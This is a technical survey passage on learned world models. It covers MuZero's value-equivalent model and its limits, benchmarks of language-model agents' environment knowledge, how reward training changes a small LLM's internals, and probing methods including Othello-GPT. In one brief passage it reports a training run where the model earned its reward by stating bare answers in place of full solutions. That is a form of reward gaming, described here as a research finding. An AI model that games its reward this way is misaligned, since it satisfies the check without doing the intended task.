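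The right way to fix a failing agent depends on why it fails. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model should help if that model caused the failure, but could make matters worse if the reward model is wrong, because the agent would then pursue the wrong goal more competently.

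## Testing the learned model inside MuZero

The shield collector's mistakes are hard to diagnose because its network has no separate part that predicts what will happen next. DeepMind's MuZero has a learned model that does this, and researchers can run it by itself on any sequence of actions and compare its predictions with the real game. MuZero's training is also close to what the theory of value equivalence describes, where a model only has to get the agent's value calculations right.

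### How MuZero plans and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions, all neural networks. The representation function, or encoder, turns past observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action. MuZero can look ahead through a sequence of moves without playing them by applying the dynamics function repeatedly.

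It chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows actions through the tree until it reaches one that the search hasn't tried. The dynamics function then supplies a new hidden state, the prediction function estimates its value, and the search averages that value into its estimates for the actions that led there. At every state s on the way, the simulation takes the action a with the highest score:

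Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found so far, and P, the policy prior, is the probability from the prediction function. N(s) is the number of simulations that have chosen an action in s, and N(s, a) is the number that chose a. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. After 50 simulations in Atari or 800 in board games, MuZero picks a move, favouring those the search visited most.

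To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first position, and runs the recorded actions through the dynamics function for K steps, usually five. Training reduces the loss

Σ [ l_r(u_k, r_k) + l_v(z_k, v_k) + l_p(π_k, p_k) ] + λ‖θ‖², summed over k = 0 to K

Here r_k, v_k and p_k are the reward, value and policy predicted after k steps. The reward target u_k is the reward the agent received. The value target z_k is the final result in board games; in Atari, it is the sum of the next few real rewards and the search's estimate of later rewards. The policy target π_k is the share of search visits each action received at that point. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

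No term compares a hidden state with the next observation. Later observations affect the loss only through the search results. Suppose the corridor agent, with its original goal, toggles in cell 2. The targets for the next step are a reward of 0, a value of 0.9 and the action "right", and they would be the same if toggling did nothing. A dynamics function that loses track of the lamp therefore pays no penalty. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this freedom. They argue that models trained to reconstruct whole screens spend most of their capacity on detail that may not matter. (A later section covers probes of agents such as IRIS and DIAMOND, whose models do predict observations.)

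### Accuracy on and off the agent's usual path

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave each model a real starting state and a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the sum with the total the environment would have given. This is a fair test of a value-equivalent model because it doesn't require the model's hidden states to resemble the environment's states.

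The researchers first tested the models on the agents' own behaviour. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the number of steps. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

Jinke He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two environments. In all three environments and throughout training, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This fits the analysis by Grimm and colleagues, which ties MuZero's loss to the model's accuracy for the single policy the agent is following.

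Many of those sequences were ones that no sensible player would choose, so errors about them need not hurt planning. In a more important test, the researchers saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Models were most accurate about the policy from their own stage, and early models in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander made large errors about later policies. If a model doesn't rate a better policy higher, searching deeper in it won't help the agent find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn much the same reward over five steps.

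### How the policy prior hides the errors

MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search rarely tries the actions its model gets wrong. The faulty corridor model described earlier predicts that toggling teleports the agent to cell 4 and earns the reward. Suppose the agent is in cell 1, its policy prior gives "right" a probability of 0.98 and "toggle" 0.01, and c stays at 1.25. After 50 simulations that all start with "right", "right" scores about 0.98 and "toggle" about 0.09 (counting an untried action's Q as 0). The search would need thousands of simulations before it tried toggling. If the three actions had equal probabilities, it would try toggling within the first ten simulations, find a predicted reward of 1, and recommend toggling.

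He and colleagues ran this comparison on their trained agents, searching once with the learned prior and once with a uniform one. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value estimates for new states with random play inside the model. Without the learned prior, search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search in the true simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

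With the prior restored and enough simulations, search beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gains were still small compared with those from the true simulator. In Breakout, search never beat the prior. In Cart Pole, the researchers also measured the model's errors along the paths the search explored, and found smaller errors when the prior guided it.

Breakout is weaker evidence than the other two because removing the prior didn't widen the gap any more for the learned model than for the true simulator. Part of the trouble may be that Breakout is hard to search without the prior.

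The prior learns to imitate the search, and the search chooses the moves that become training data, so all three tend to stay in the same region. High scores in normal play are therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate outside that region. He et al. suspect that learning the model helps mainly by improving the representation the network uses to estimate values and policies, and that planning contributes less than MuZero's design suggests.

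Go looks like a counterexample, because MuZero still matched search with the exact rules when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds of search per move, against about 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari, by contrast, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. The Go model must be accurate over a wide range of plausible moves, but the policy prior guided those searches, so they don't show how accurate the model is for moves the agent would seldom consider.

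A structural model should also help an agent adjust when part of its environment changes. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) measured how well agents adapt to a local change in Mountain Car, a task where the agent must build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero did much better than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, but fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour. Results from simpler agents in the same paper suggest that one cause is tying the model to the current policy, which can speed up learning of a single task but make the agent slower to adapt.

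### Imagined states and observed states

MuZero's hidden states provide evidence about how it organises its knowledge. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small agents on Mountain Car with hidden states of only four or eight numbers, so that they could plot them. They traced one path by encoding every real observation from a successful run, and a second by encoding only the first observation and letting the dynamics function produce the remaining states. The two paths should have coincided, but the second regularly moved into a different region.

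An agent like this has one code for a state it observes and another for the same state when its model predicts it. It may have to learn the same facts twice, which is a kind of fragmentation, but its predictions can still be right in both codes. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents by showing them the real state only once every so many steps. Every version still solved Mountain Car with 10 steps between observations, although training had run the model for only three steps at a time. One version, with an added loss that pulled the two codes together, could handle 200. These results come from a single run of each version. The encoder also preserved much of the car's position and velocity without being directly trained to, which is unsurprising because both affect the value in this task.

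Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, offer a possible explanation for the two codes. They study controllers that minimise a cost in linear systems with random noise. Rotating or mirroring the hidden state can leave the predicted costs unchanged. A learner that predicts costs only one step ahead may therefore produce next states that are rotated or mirrored relative to the encoded ones. They recommend predicting several steps ahead or aligning the codes explicitly. MuZero is already trained to predict several steps ahead, and its networks aren't linear, so this may be only part of the explanation.

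Tian and colleagues also prove that a MuZero-style learner with enough data can find a near-optimal controller by predicting costs alone. The proof requires, among other things, that the training data come from random actions and that every part of the state eventually affect the cost. The corridor's lamp does not meet the second condition under the original goal, because it never affects the cost.

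In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns its hidden states back into boards or screens. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards followed the real game closely even after many steps of the dynamics function, with some blurred or misplaced stones. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, the decoded screens stayed close to the real game for five steps, the number used in training, and then drifted away. The decoder's loss also shaped the hidden states, so these models may have kept more visual detail than ordinary MuZero would, although playing strength changed little overall.

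The Gomoku search trees contained impossible positions, with stones placed on occupied points or moves made after the game had ended. The decoder produced blurry images of these positions. But the predicted values still matched the result of the game for about ten moves past its end, so the model had kept the information needed for planning there.

Averaging also reduces the effect of errors on the search. If each simulation returns the true value plus an error, errors in opposite directions cancel when the results are averaged. Guei and colleagues found that averaging over more steps greatly reduced the error in Go. In Pong, the errors were consistently in one direction, so averaging did not reduce them, though they stayed bounded. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands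 of simulations.

### What an added prediction loss changes

If reward, value and policy targets leave gaps in the model, an obvious remedy is to train it to predict more. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added three self-supervised losses to MuZero, one at a time. The targets for these losses come from the agent's observations instead of its rewards. The reconstruction loss trains the model to predict future images. The contrastive loss trains it to tell a real future observation from an unrelated one. The self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own future hidden states.

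The agents trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 games in Procgen, then played new levels. In Meta-World, they controlled a robot arm and trained on 10 tasks (ML-10) or 45 (ML-45) before trying new ones without further training.

| Agent | Procgen, new levels (normalised score) | ML-10, new tasks | ML-45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Q-learning that also learns a MuZero-style model | 0.45 | – | – |
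| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 | – | – |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.64 | – | – |

All three losses helped on Procgen. The second row also supports He and colleagues' suspicion, since learning a model improved Q-learning even when the agent didn't plan with it.

To see what had changed, Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder on ordinary MuZero without letting it alter the hidden states. In the game Chaser, the current hidden state contained the character's precise position, but the state predicted five steps ahead did not. When MuZero was trained with the reconstruction loss, the predicted state contained it too. The character's position surely matters for reward in Chaser, so value equivalence doesn't justify leaving it out. The training signal seems to have been too weak to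 teach the model everything it needed for the task.

Extra losses barely helped with only 10 training levels per game, so they didn't make up for narrow data. The large gains appeared with 100 or more levels.

On Meta-World's new tasks, reconstruction made no clear difference. This doesn't show that the model of the arm was bad, because the agents also had to work out what each new task rewarded. After training on the new tasks, the reconstruction agents finished slightly ahead (97.5% against 94.1% on ML-10, and 81.7% against 76.7% on ML-45), but they did no better over that training as a whole. Anand and colleagues suggest several causes, including that the data was biased towards the original tasks and that finding the new rewards may have been the bottleneck.

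### Later agents

He and colleagues worked with small, deterministic environments, and they warn against extending their conclusions to agents that train with additional losses, as many of MuZero's successors do. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, tested related agents on simulated humanoids and dogs. In the humanoid tasks, a value-based model loss achieved almost nothing until they added a loss for predicting the next hidden state.

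They also examined randomness, which He and colleagues had left out. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model that always predicts a single next state can still give correct one-step value predictions in a random environment. Suppose the corridor's toggle works with probability 0.7 and the agent is in cell 3 with the lamp on, aiming to enter cell 4 with the lamp off. Cell 3 is worth 1 with the lamp off and about 0.86 with it on, so the average value after trying the toggle is about 0.96. The dynamics function only needs to output a hidden state with that value. Such a state matches neither outcome, and nobody could read the toggle's reliability from it.

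A model that samples from several possible next states could represent both outcomes, but Voelcker and colleagues show that the usual loss favours models that are too certain. For a sampling model, this loss equals the intended error plus the variance of the values the model predicts. Subtracting an estimate of the variance corrects the problem. This correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on the humanoid tasks and had less effect on the dog tasks.

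*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports the same weakness away from familiar behaviour in TD-MPC2, a later planning agent for continuous control. TD-MPC2's planner collects the data, while its value function evaluates a separate learned policy. When the planner and policy choose different actions, errors in the value estimates for the policy's actions go uncorrected, and the agent persistently overestimates values. Keeping the policy closer to the recorded data reduced the problem.

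*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports an error in the other direction. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner estimated the values of a much stronger agent's actions in a simulated dog-running task. Its estimates were nearly the same for every episode and far below the true values. Training with the planner, which also tries many random action sequences, made the errors much smaller. Both results concern value estimates, so they don't show how accurately TD-MPC2's dynamics model predicts the same unfamiliar actions.

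## What language-model agents know about the environments they work in

MuZero learns only from play, whereas developers build language-model agents on networks that have already learned from an enormous amount of text. To turn such a network into an agent, developers give it a goal, a list of possible actions, and a running record of what it has done and seen. This text is the agent's context, and the network uses it to choose each action.

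A language-model agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns about a new environment has to be in its context or in notes saved elsewhere. A pretrained agent starts with far more knowledge than it needs to earn its reward. It is less clear how much it learns about an unfamiliar environment while working there, and what further training on reward adds to its knowledge or removes from it.

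An agent with broad knowledge may still make little use of it. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe many current agents as largely reactive, going from the latest observation to the next action without an explicit model of the environment. One remedy is to train them to predict transitions, as described earlier. One kind of test is also much easier with language-model agents, because researchers can ask them questions.

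### Quizzing agents about where they have been

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, in which an agent completes tasks in a text game and then answers questions about the game's world. The researchers generated 30 worlds and added locks, useless keys and irrelevant objects. The smallest worlds had 3 to 5 rooms and the largest had 16 to 20. The researchers chose the tasks so that an agent that completed them all would pass through every reachable room and handle every relevant object. There were 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

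Some questions are about where objects are, and these test the agent's state representation. Others are about which rooms connect, what direction one room is from another, and which key fits which lock. These test part of a world model, because an agent that knows the answers can predict what will happen if it walks east or tries a key. The last group is about properties such as whether a box is locked, which an agent can discover only by trying to open it.

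The correct answers depend on what each agent saw. If an agent never entered the kitchen, the correct response to a question about the kitchen's contents is that the question can't be answered. The table gives the results for agents without a separate memory system.

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score | Locations | Connections | Keys and locks | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 51.7% | 43.5% | 35.9% |
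| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 68.4% | 59.5% | 49.4% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 56.4% | 38.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 69.9% | 44.3% | 43.7% |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but had the lowest quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed half as many and had the highest score. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest worlds and far fewer in the larger, harder ones, but its quiz score stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment.

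The scoring may exaggerate this difference. An agent that gets stuck early sees little of the world, so "can't be answered" becomes the correct response to more of its questions. That could be why Qwen3-32B did so well on the quiz, and why quiz scores held up in large worlds where agents failed more tasks. Scoring each agent only on the questions it had evidence to answer would better measure what it had learned.

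All four models did worst on questions about properties. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since agents that aim to finish a task in few steps have no reason to examine every object. We would expect this of goal-directed agents, but the quiz is weak evidence for it, because an agent that never examined an object could still get the mark by admitting that it didn't know. Wrong answers must therefore come from agents that misread or forgot the evidence they had, or that guessed.

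Liu and colleagues also tested three of the models with three memory systems each. These systems save extracts or summaries of the history and retrieve them when needed. Task success fell in all nine combinations, by between 7 and 22 percentage points. The quiz score fell in seven and never rose by more than 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that summaries lose details, such as which door led where, and don't organize the rest into anything like a map.

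The agents that kept their full history did better, but they still got over 40% of the questions wrong. The history lists moves and observations in the order they happened, so an agent has to combine entries from many turns to work out, for example, whether the pantry is north of the cellar. The low scores for connections and directions could therefore reflect poorly organised knowledge as much as missing knowledge.

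### Exploring without a reward

In Task2Quiz, the tasks largely determined where the agents went. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a protocol in which an agent first explores an environment without tasks or rewards. The agent can explore for as long as it likes and restart the environment at any time. The researchers then test it in an environment derived from the first. The agent knows beforehand what kind of test to expect, but not the details.

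AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds whose rules the agent has to discover. Some imitate plant growth or the building of sandcastles, and others are strategy games. Each world has three tests:

- In the prediction test, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks, from six options, what the hidden part of the last frame contains.
- In the change-detection test, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late report and nothing for one that comes too early.
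- In the planning test, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people, whose combined score was 90.2%. The best of the five models they first tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. They later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% for prediction, 19.8% for change detection and 55.8% for planning. In 12 of the worlds, every model scored zero on every test. Stronger models have appeared since then, including two in the next experiment, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

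The human score also represents fairly good human performance. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score because many participants seemed to put in little effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives humans full marks if about five of the 20 succeed. The models had one attempt each. The gap between the models and a typical participant would therefore be smaller than the reported gap.

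People and models explored differently. Restarting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the distinct actions people took, but together they made up less than 7% for each of the original models. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done with small variations, as someone would to isolate the effect of a single action. The models' actions before and after a restart had much less in common.

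Poor exploration accounts for only part of the gap. While exploring, people triggered an average of 92.5% of each world's conditional rules at least once, and the models averaged between 69% and 83%. Models did somewhat better in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules (correlations of 0.29 to 0.40). But o3 triggered 78% of the rules and still scored only 27.5%, so it must have failed to learn or apply many rules whose effects it had seen. Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept to a rule they had inferred earlier even after noticing evidence against it.

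Claude Opus 4.6 did best at planning and worst at detecting changes. An agent with a patchy model might show this pattern, because planning requires only the rules that affect the target, while detecting a change could require knowing any of the rules. The scoring could also produce it, because random moves can solve some of the easier planning problems, while guessing too early in the change-detection test earns no credit.

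An agent can't discover some facts just by looking. The stiffness of a beam, for example, shows only when something bends it. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated laboratory of 35 experiments built around such facts. The agent controls a robot arm, reads instruments through cameras, and decides what to measure. The hidden quantities are new each time, so the agent can't recall the answers from pretraining.

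The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks. Many of the failures came from difficulty carrying out physical operations. On five of the tasks, three agents went from success rates of at most 20% to at least 70% when the software carried out every physical operation for them. Explaining the method to them didn't help. Other failures came from giving up too soon. In tasks that called for the best possible design, such as the bridge that carries the most weight, the agents measured at most one design in 80% of runs.

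### Identifying a rule and failing to carry it out

In AutumnBench, agents struggled to discover the rules. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents followed a rule they were given. Its benchmark has 110 tasks on websites and a computer desktop and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has a rule that can't be guessed from the goal, such as which letter case to use when rewriting a notification. The agent reads the rule as text or infers it from a video of someone applying it.

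Before its first action, the agent also answers a multiple-choice question about the rule. The researchers ask it in a separate copy of the agent's context, so neither the question nor the answer can affect the agent's actions. On a subset of the tasks, with the rules shown on video, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching runs. On the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the runs. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, answered every robot question correctly and succeeded in 5.9% of the runs. Agents hardly ever succeeded after a wrong answer.

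This is the opposite of GPT-5.1's result in Task2Quiz, where it did better at the tasks than at the questions. A run can fail for reasons unrelated to the rule, so this result doesn't show that the agents had knowledge they didn't use, like the corridor agent with its unused rules. An agent might know which blocks to stack and in what order, and then drop one. The very low success rate with robots suggests this kind of failure, as does the effect of difficulty. With video rules, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 89% of easy computer tasks and 62% of hard ones, which required long workflows across several applications.

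Comparing different rules for the same task is more informative. Qingle Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of every rule, each requiring different behaviour from the same starting situation. In the subset of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 48.6% of tasks with each of two versions and on 75.7% with the third. It succeeded with all three on only 37.8%. The goal and the application stayed the same, so the rule must have made some difference. The researchers suggest that some versions may fit the agent's existing habits better, in which case the agent sometimes follows a habit even when it can identify the rule. Some versions may also require more work.

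The same experiment is good evidence that agents do use the rule when they succeed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 5.4% of the computer tasks without any rule, 67.6% with the rule as text, and 75.7% with the video. An agent acting on a fixed habit could satisfy at most one version of each rule, so success with all three versions means the rule changed what the agent did.

Models also differed in how well they applied a rule to new cases. Given a video to copy, the four weaker models succeeded on 84.6% of a small set of computer tasks when the situation was identical to the one in the video, but on only 46.2% when the researchers generated a new instance of the same task. Evidently, these models were often repeating the demonstrated actions rather than learning the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed above 85% on average. They also did about as well when the task moved to an application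 with a different layout, which suggests that they had learned a general rule.

Most of these rules, though, describe what a user wants rather than how the environment responds to actions. For example, an agent told to write a notice in capitals learns nothing new about what clicking a button does. ICLWorld can therefore show whether agents act on knowledge in their context, but it doesn't measure their world models.

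### What reward training changes inside a language model

Developers only partly disclose how they trained the agents in these tests, so the results can't show what training on reward changed in the agents. Showing that requires comparing a model before and after the training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the internals of small language models before and after they were trained to solve maths problems.

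The study used a sparse autoencoder. The activations at one point in a network form a long list of numbers, and individual numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild the list by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and interpret each one by looking at the text that activates it most. In the main experiment, the list had 1,536 numbers and the dictionary had 12,288 features, of which the autoencoder could use 32 at a time.

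Two autoencoders trained separately will divide up the activations differently, so the features from before and after training wouldn't correspond. Du and colleagues avoided this by training a single autoencoder on activations from every stage of training and then freezing it. They could then define the drift of a feature f as

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(t) is the feature's average activation across the test examples at training step t, and T is the last step. A positive drift means that training made the feature more active.

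The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a reward only when its answer was correct and in a required format. During 600 training steps, about ten features changed substantially, most of them close to the model's output. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Some of those that became less active responded to the objects and units in the problem.

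The researchers then took the original model and added the strengthened features to its activations while it solved problems.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before reward training, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

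Adding the features reproduced nearly the whole effect of training, and most of that effect was on format. The share of correct answers in any format rose too little to distinguish from chance. Training had mainly taught the model to format answers it could already produce. After another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose to 40.8%, so longer training seems to have improved the reasoning as well.

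A test with a related model supports this reading. Du and colleagues found 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. Training had made correct solutions more likely, but the original model could already produce them.

One of their training runs appeared to have gone badly wrong, because the model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens (words or parts of words) to 9. The model had learned to earn the reward on these problems by stating only the answer. It still wrote out solutions of normal length for problems from outside the training set, so it had not lost that ability. This is close to the prediction from the earlier argument about gradient descent.

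Other researchers disagree about how general this is. According to Du and colleagues, Yang Yue and co-authors found in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, without extending what it can solve. Yihong Dong and co-authors reported in 2026 that it can shrink the range of problems a model can solve, but Mingjie Liu and co-authors found in 2025 that prolonged training can widen that range. The extra 2,000 steps in Du and colleagues' own experiment suggest that the length of training may explain some of the disagreement.

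None of this settles whether reward training removes knowledge of an environment. Du and colleagues studied short maths problems, which don't involve acting in an environment, and their causal tests gave clean results only on the smallest model. The autoencoder explained slightly less than half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed other changes. A feature that becomes less active may also still be available for a different problem. A more direct experiment would train an agent on reward in one environment and measure, before and after training, what it knows about the parts that never affect the reward.

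### Why correct answers may not reflect what guides action

The obvious way for such an experiment to measure knowledge is to ask the agent questions, but a question also tells the agent which fact matters. Suppose a language-model agent in the corridor has read that cell 4 stays locked while the lamp is on. If someone asks what it must do before entering cell 4, it only has to find that sentence in its context. When it is choosing a move, nothing directs it to the lamp, and it may just keep moving right. The same network produces the answer and the move, but it may rely on different parts of the context for each.

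An agent's answer to a question about its environment may not come from its experience there. It could guess from pretraining alone that toggling a lamp switches it off. Multiple-choice questions make answering even easier because they include the correct rule, which the agent only has to recognise. An agent may also act on information that it fails to report, as a person can type quickly without being able to list the order of the keys.

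Researchers can separate these cases by changing the fact. In the corridor, they could rewrite the sentence so that cell 4 stays locked while the lamp is off, change nothing else, and run the agent again. If its answer changes but its moves don't, the rule affects only its answers. If it now turns the lamp on before heading for cell 4, the rule guides its actions too. ICLWorld's three versions of each rule are close to this design, and comparing each agent's answers and actions across them would show how often the two don't match.

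This works only for facts that researchers can write into the agent's context. What an agent learned in pretraining is stored in its weights, so researchers can't change it by editing text. To study that knowledge while the agent is acting, they have to examine its activations, as they have done with OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world.

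## Reading environment information from an agent's activations

Researchers usually read an agent's activations with a probe. To build one for the corridor's lamp, they run the trained agent many times, record its activations at a chosen point in the network, and label each recording with the lamp's true condition. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations, keeping the agent's weights fixed, and test it on recordings it was not trained on. A good score means the activations contain information about the lamp in a form the probe can extract.

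### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe gives each activation a weight for each possible answer, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. If h is the list of activations and W holds the weights, the probabilities of the answers are

p = softmax(W h)

where softmax turns the totals into probabilities. A non-linear probe adds a layer of its own units in between:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h))

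where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

Suppose the corridor agent sees the lamp only at the start of an episode. One of its activations is 1 if the lamp started on, and another is 1 if the agent has toggled it an odd number of times. The lamp is now on if exactly one of these activations is 1. When the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can get at most three right, while a non-linear probe can get all four. But the non-linear probe does this by computing the lamp's condition from the two activations, which the agent itself may never combine.

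For a quantity such as position, researchers train a regressor and often report R², the share of the variation it explains. A perfect regressor scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than the average scores below 0.

### Controls

The always-right agent may receive the lamp's condition as an input. Its activations can then carry that information even if training taught it nothing about the lamp, so researchers need to probe an untrained copy of the network too. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) included an untrained network in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They extracted 308 variables, such as positions and scores, from the memory of 22 Atari games, and trained linear probes to read them from networks that process the screen. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has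 a maximum of 1. The untrained network scored 0.44, compared with 0.14 for always giving the most common answer and 0.82 for a network trained directly on the correct labels.

Another control, proposed by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measures how much the probe can learn on its own. Researchers train the same probe on a control task, which replaces the real answers with random ones. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control might give each distinct word a random part of speech. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than non-linear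 ones with similar accuracy.

Low selectivity can come from a rich representation as well as from an overly powerful probe. A probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't contain the random answers. If a network encodes which word it is reading, a probe can easily learn a random label for each word. Similarly, random labels for the corridor's cells would be easy to read from a network that tracks its position precisely.

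Researchers can also design a control to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

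The test recordings also need to come from new situations, such as new levels or buildings. Consecutive moments in a game look almost the same, so splitting the recordings at random can put near-copies of the probe's training data in the test set.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of probes to look for a world model is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

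The researchers trained a small eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. The network received moves such as "C4" as arbitrary symbols, with no board and no rules. They trained one version on championship games and another on games of random legal moves. They trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest probe error across layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

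| Network | Top prediction is an illegal move | Linear probe error | Non-linear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising games can't explain how the network predicts legal moves. When Li and colleagues removed every game with a particular opening move from the random training set, which cut out a quarter of all possible games, the network's error rate rose only to 0.02%. The non-linear probe can't have worked out the board from the moves by itself either, because the same kind of probe did hardly better than a linear one on the untrained network. The recordings were split at random, so positions from one game could appear in both the probes' training and test data, but this applied to all three networks and can't account for the difference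 between them.

The board is a state representation, describing only the present position. But Othello-GPT is never given the board, so it can only track the position correctly by computing which discs each move flips. The probe results are therefore indirect evidence that it has learned how moves change the board. They don't show whether it uses one general rule or many local ones, which a later section discusses.

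Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the record. They altered the activations step by step until the probe's output for one tile changed, for example from white to black. They repeated this over several layers, because later layers could otherwise recover the original board from unaltered activations. The altered board had a different set of legal moves. The researchers took that number of the network's most probable moves, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. For another 1,000 positions that could never occur in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network's predictions therefore depended on the record, even for boards unlike any it had trained on.

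The linear probes did badly because researchers had trained them to classify each disc by colour. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), Neel Nanda and co-authors later found, in 2023, that linear probes had an error below 10% if they classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. The network therefore did represent the board in a simple form. Colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe fails to combine these two facts for the same reason that it failed with the lamp.

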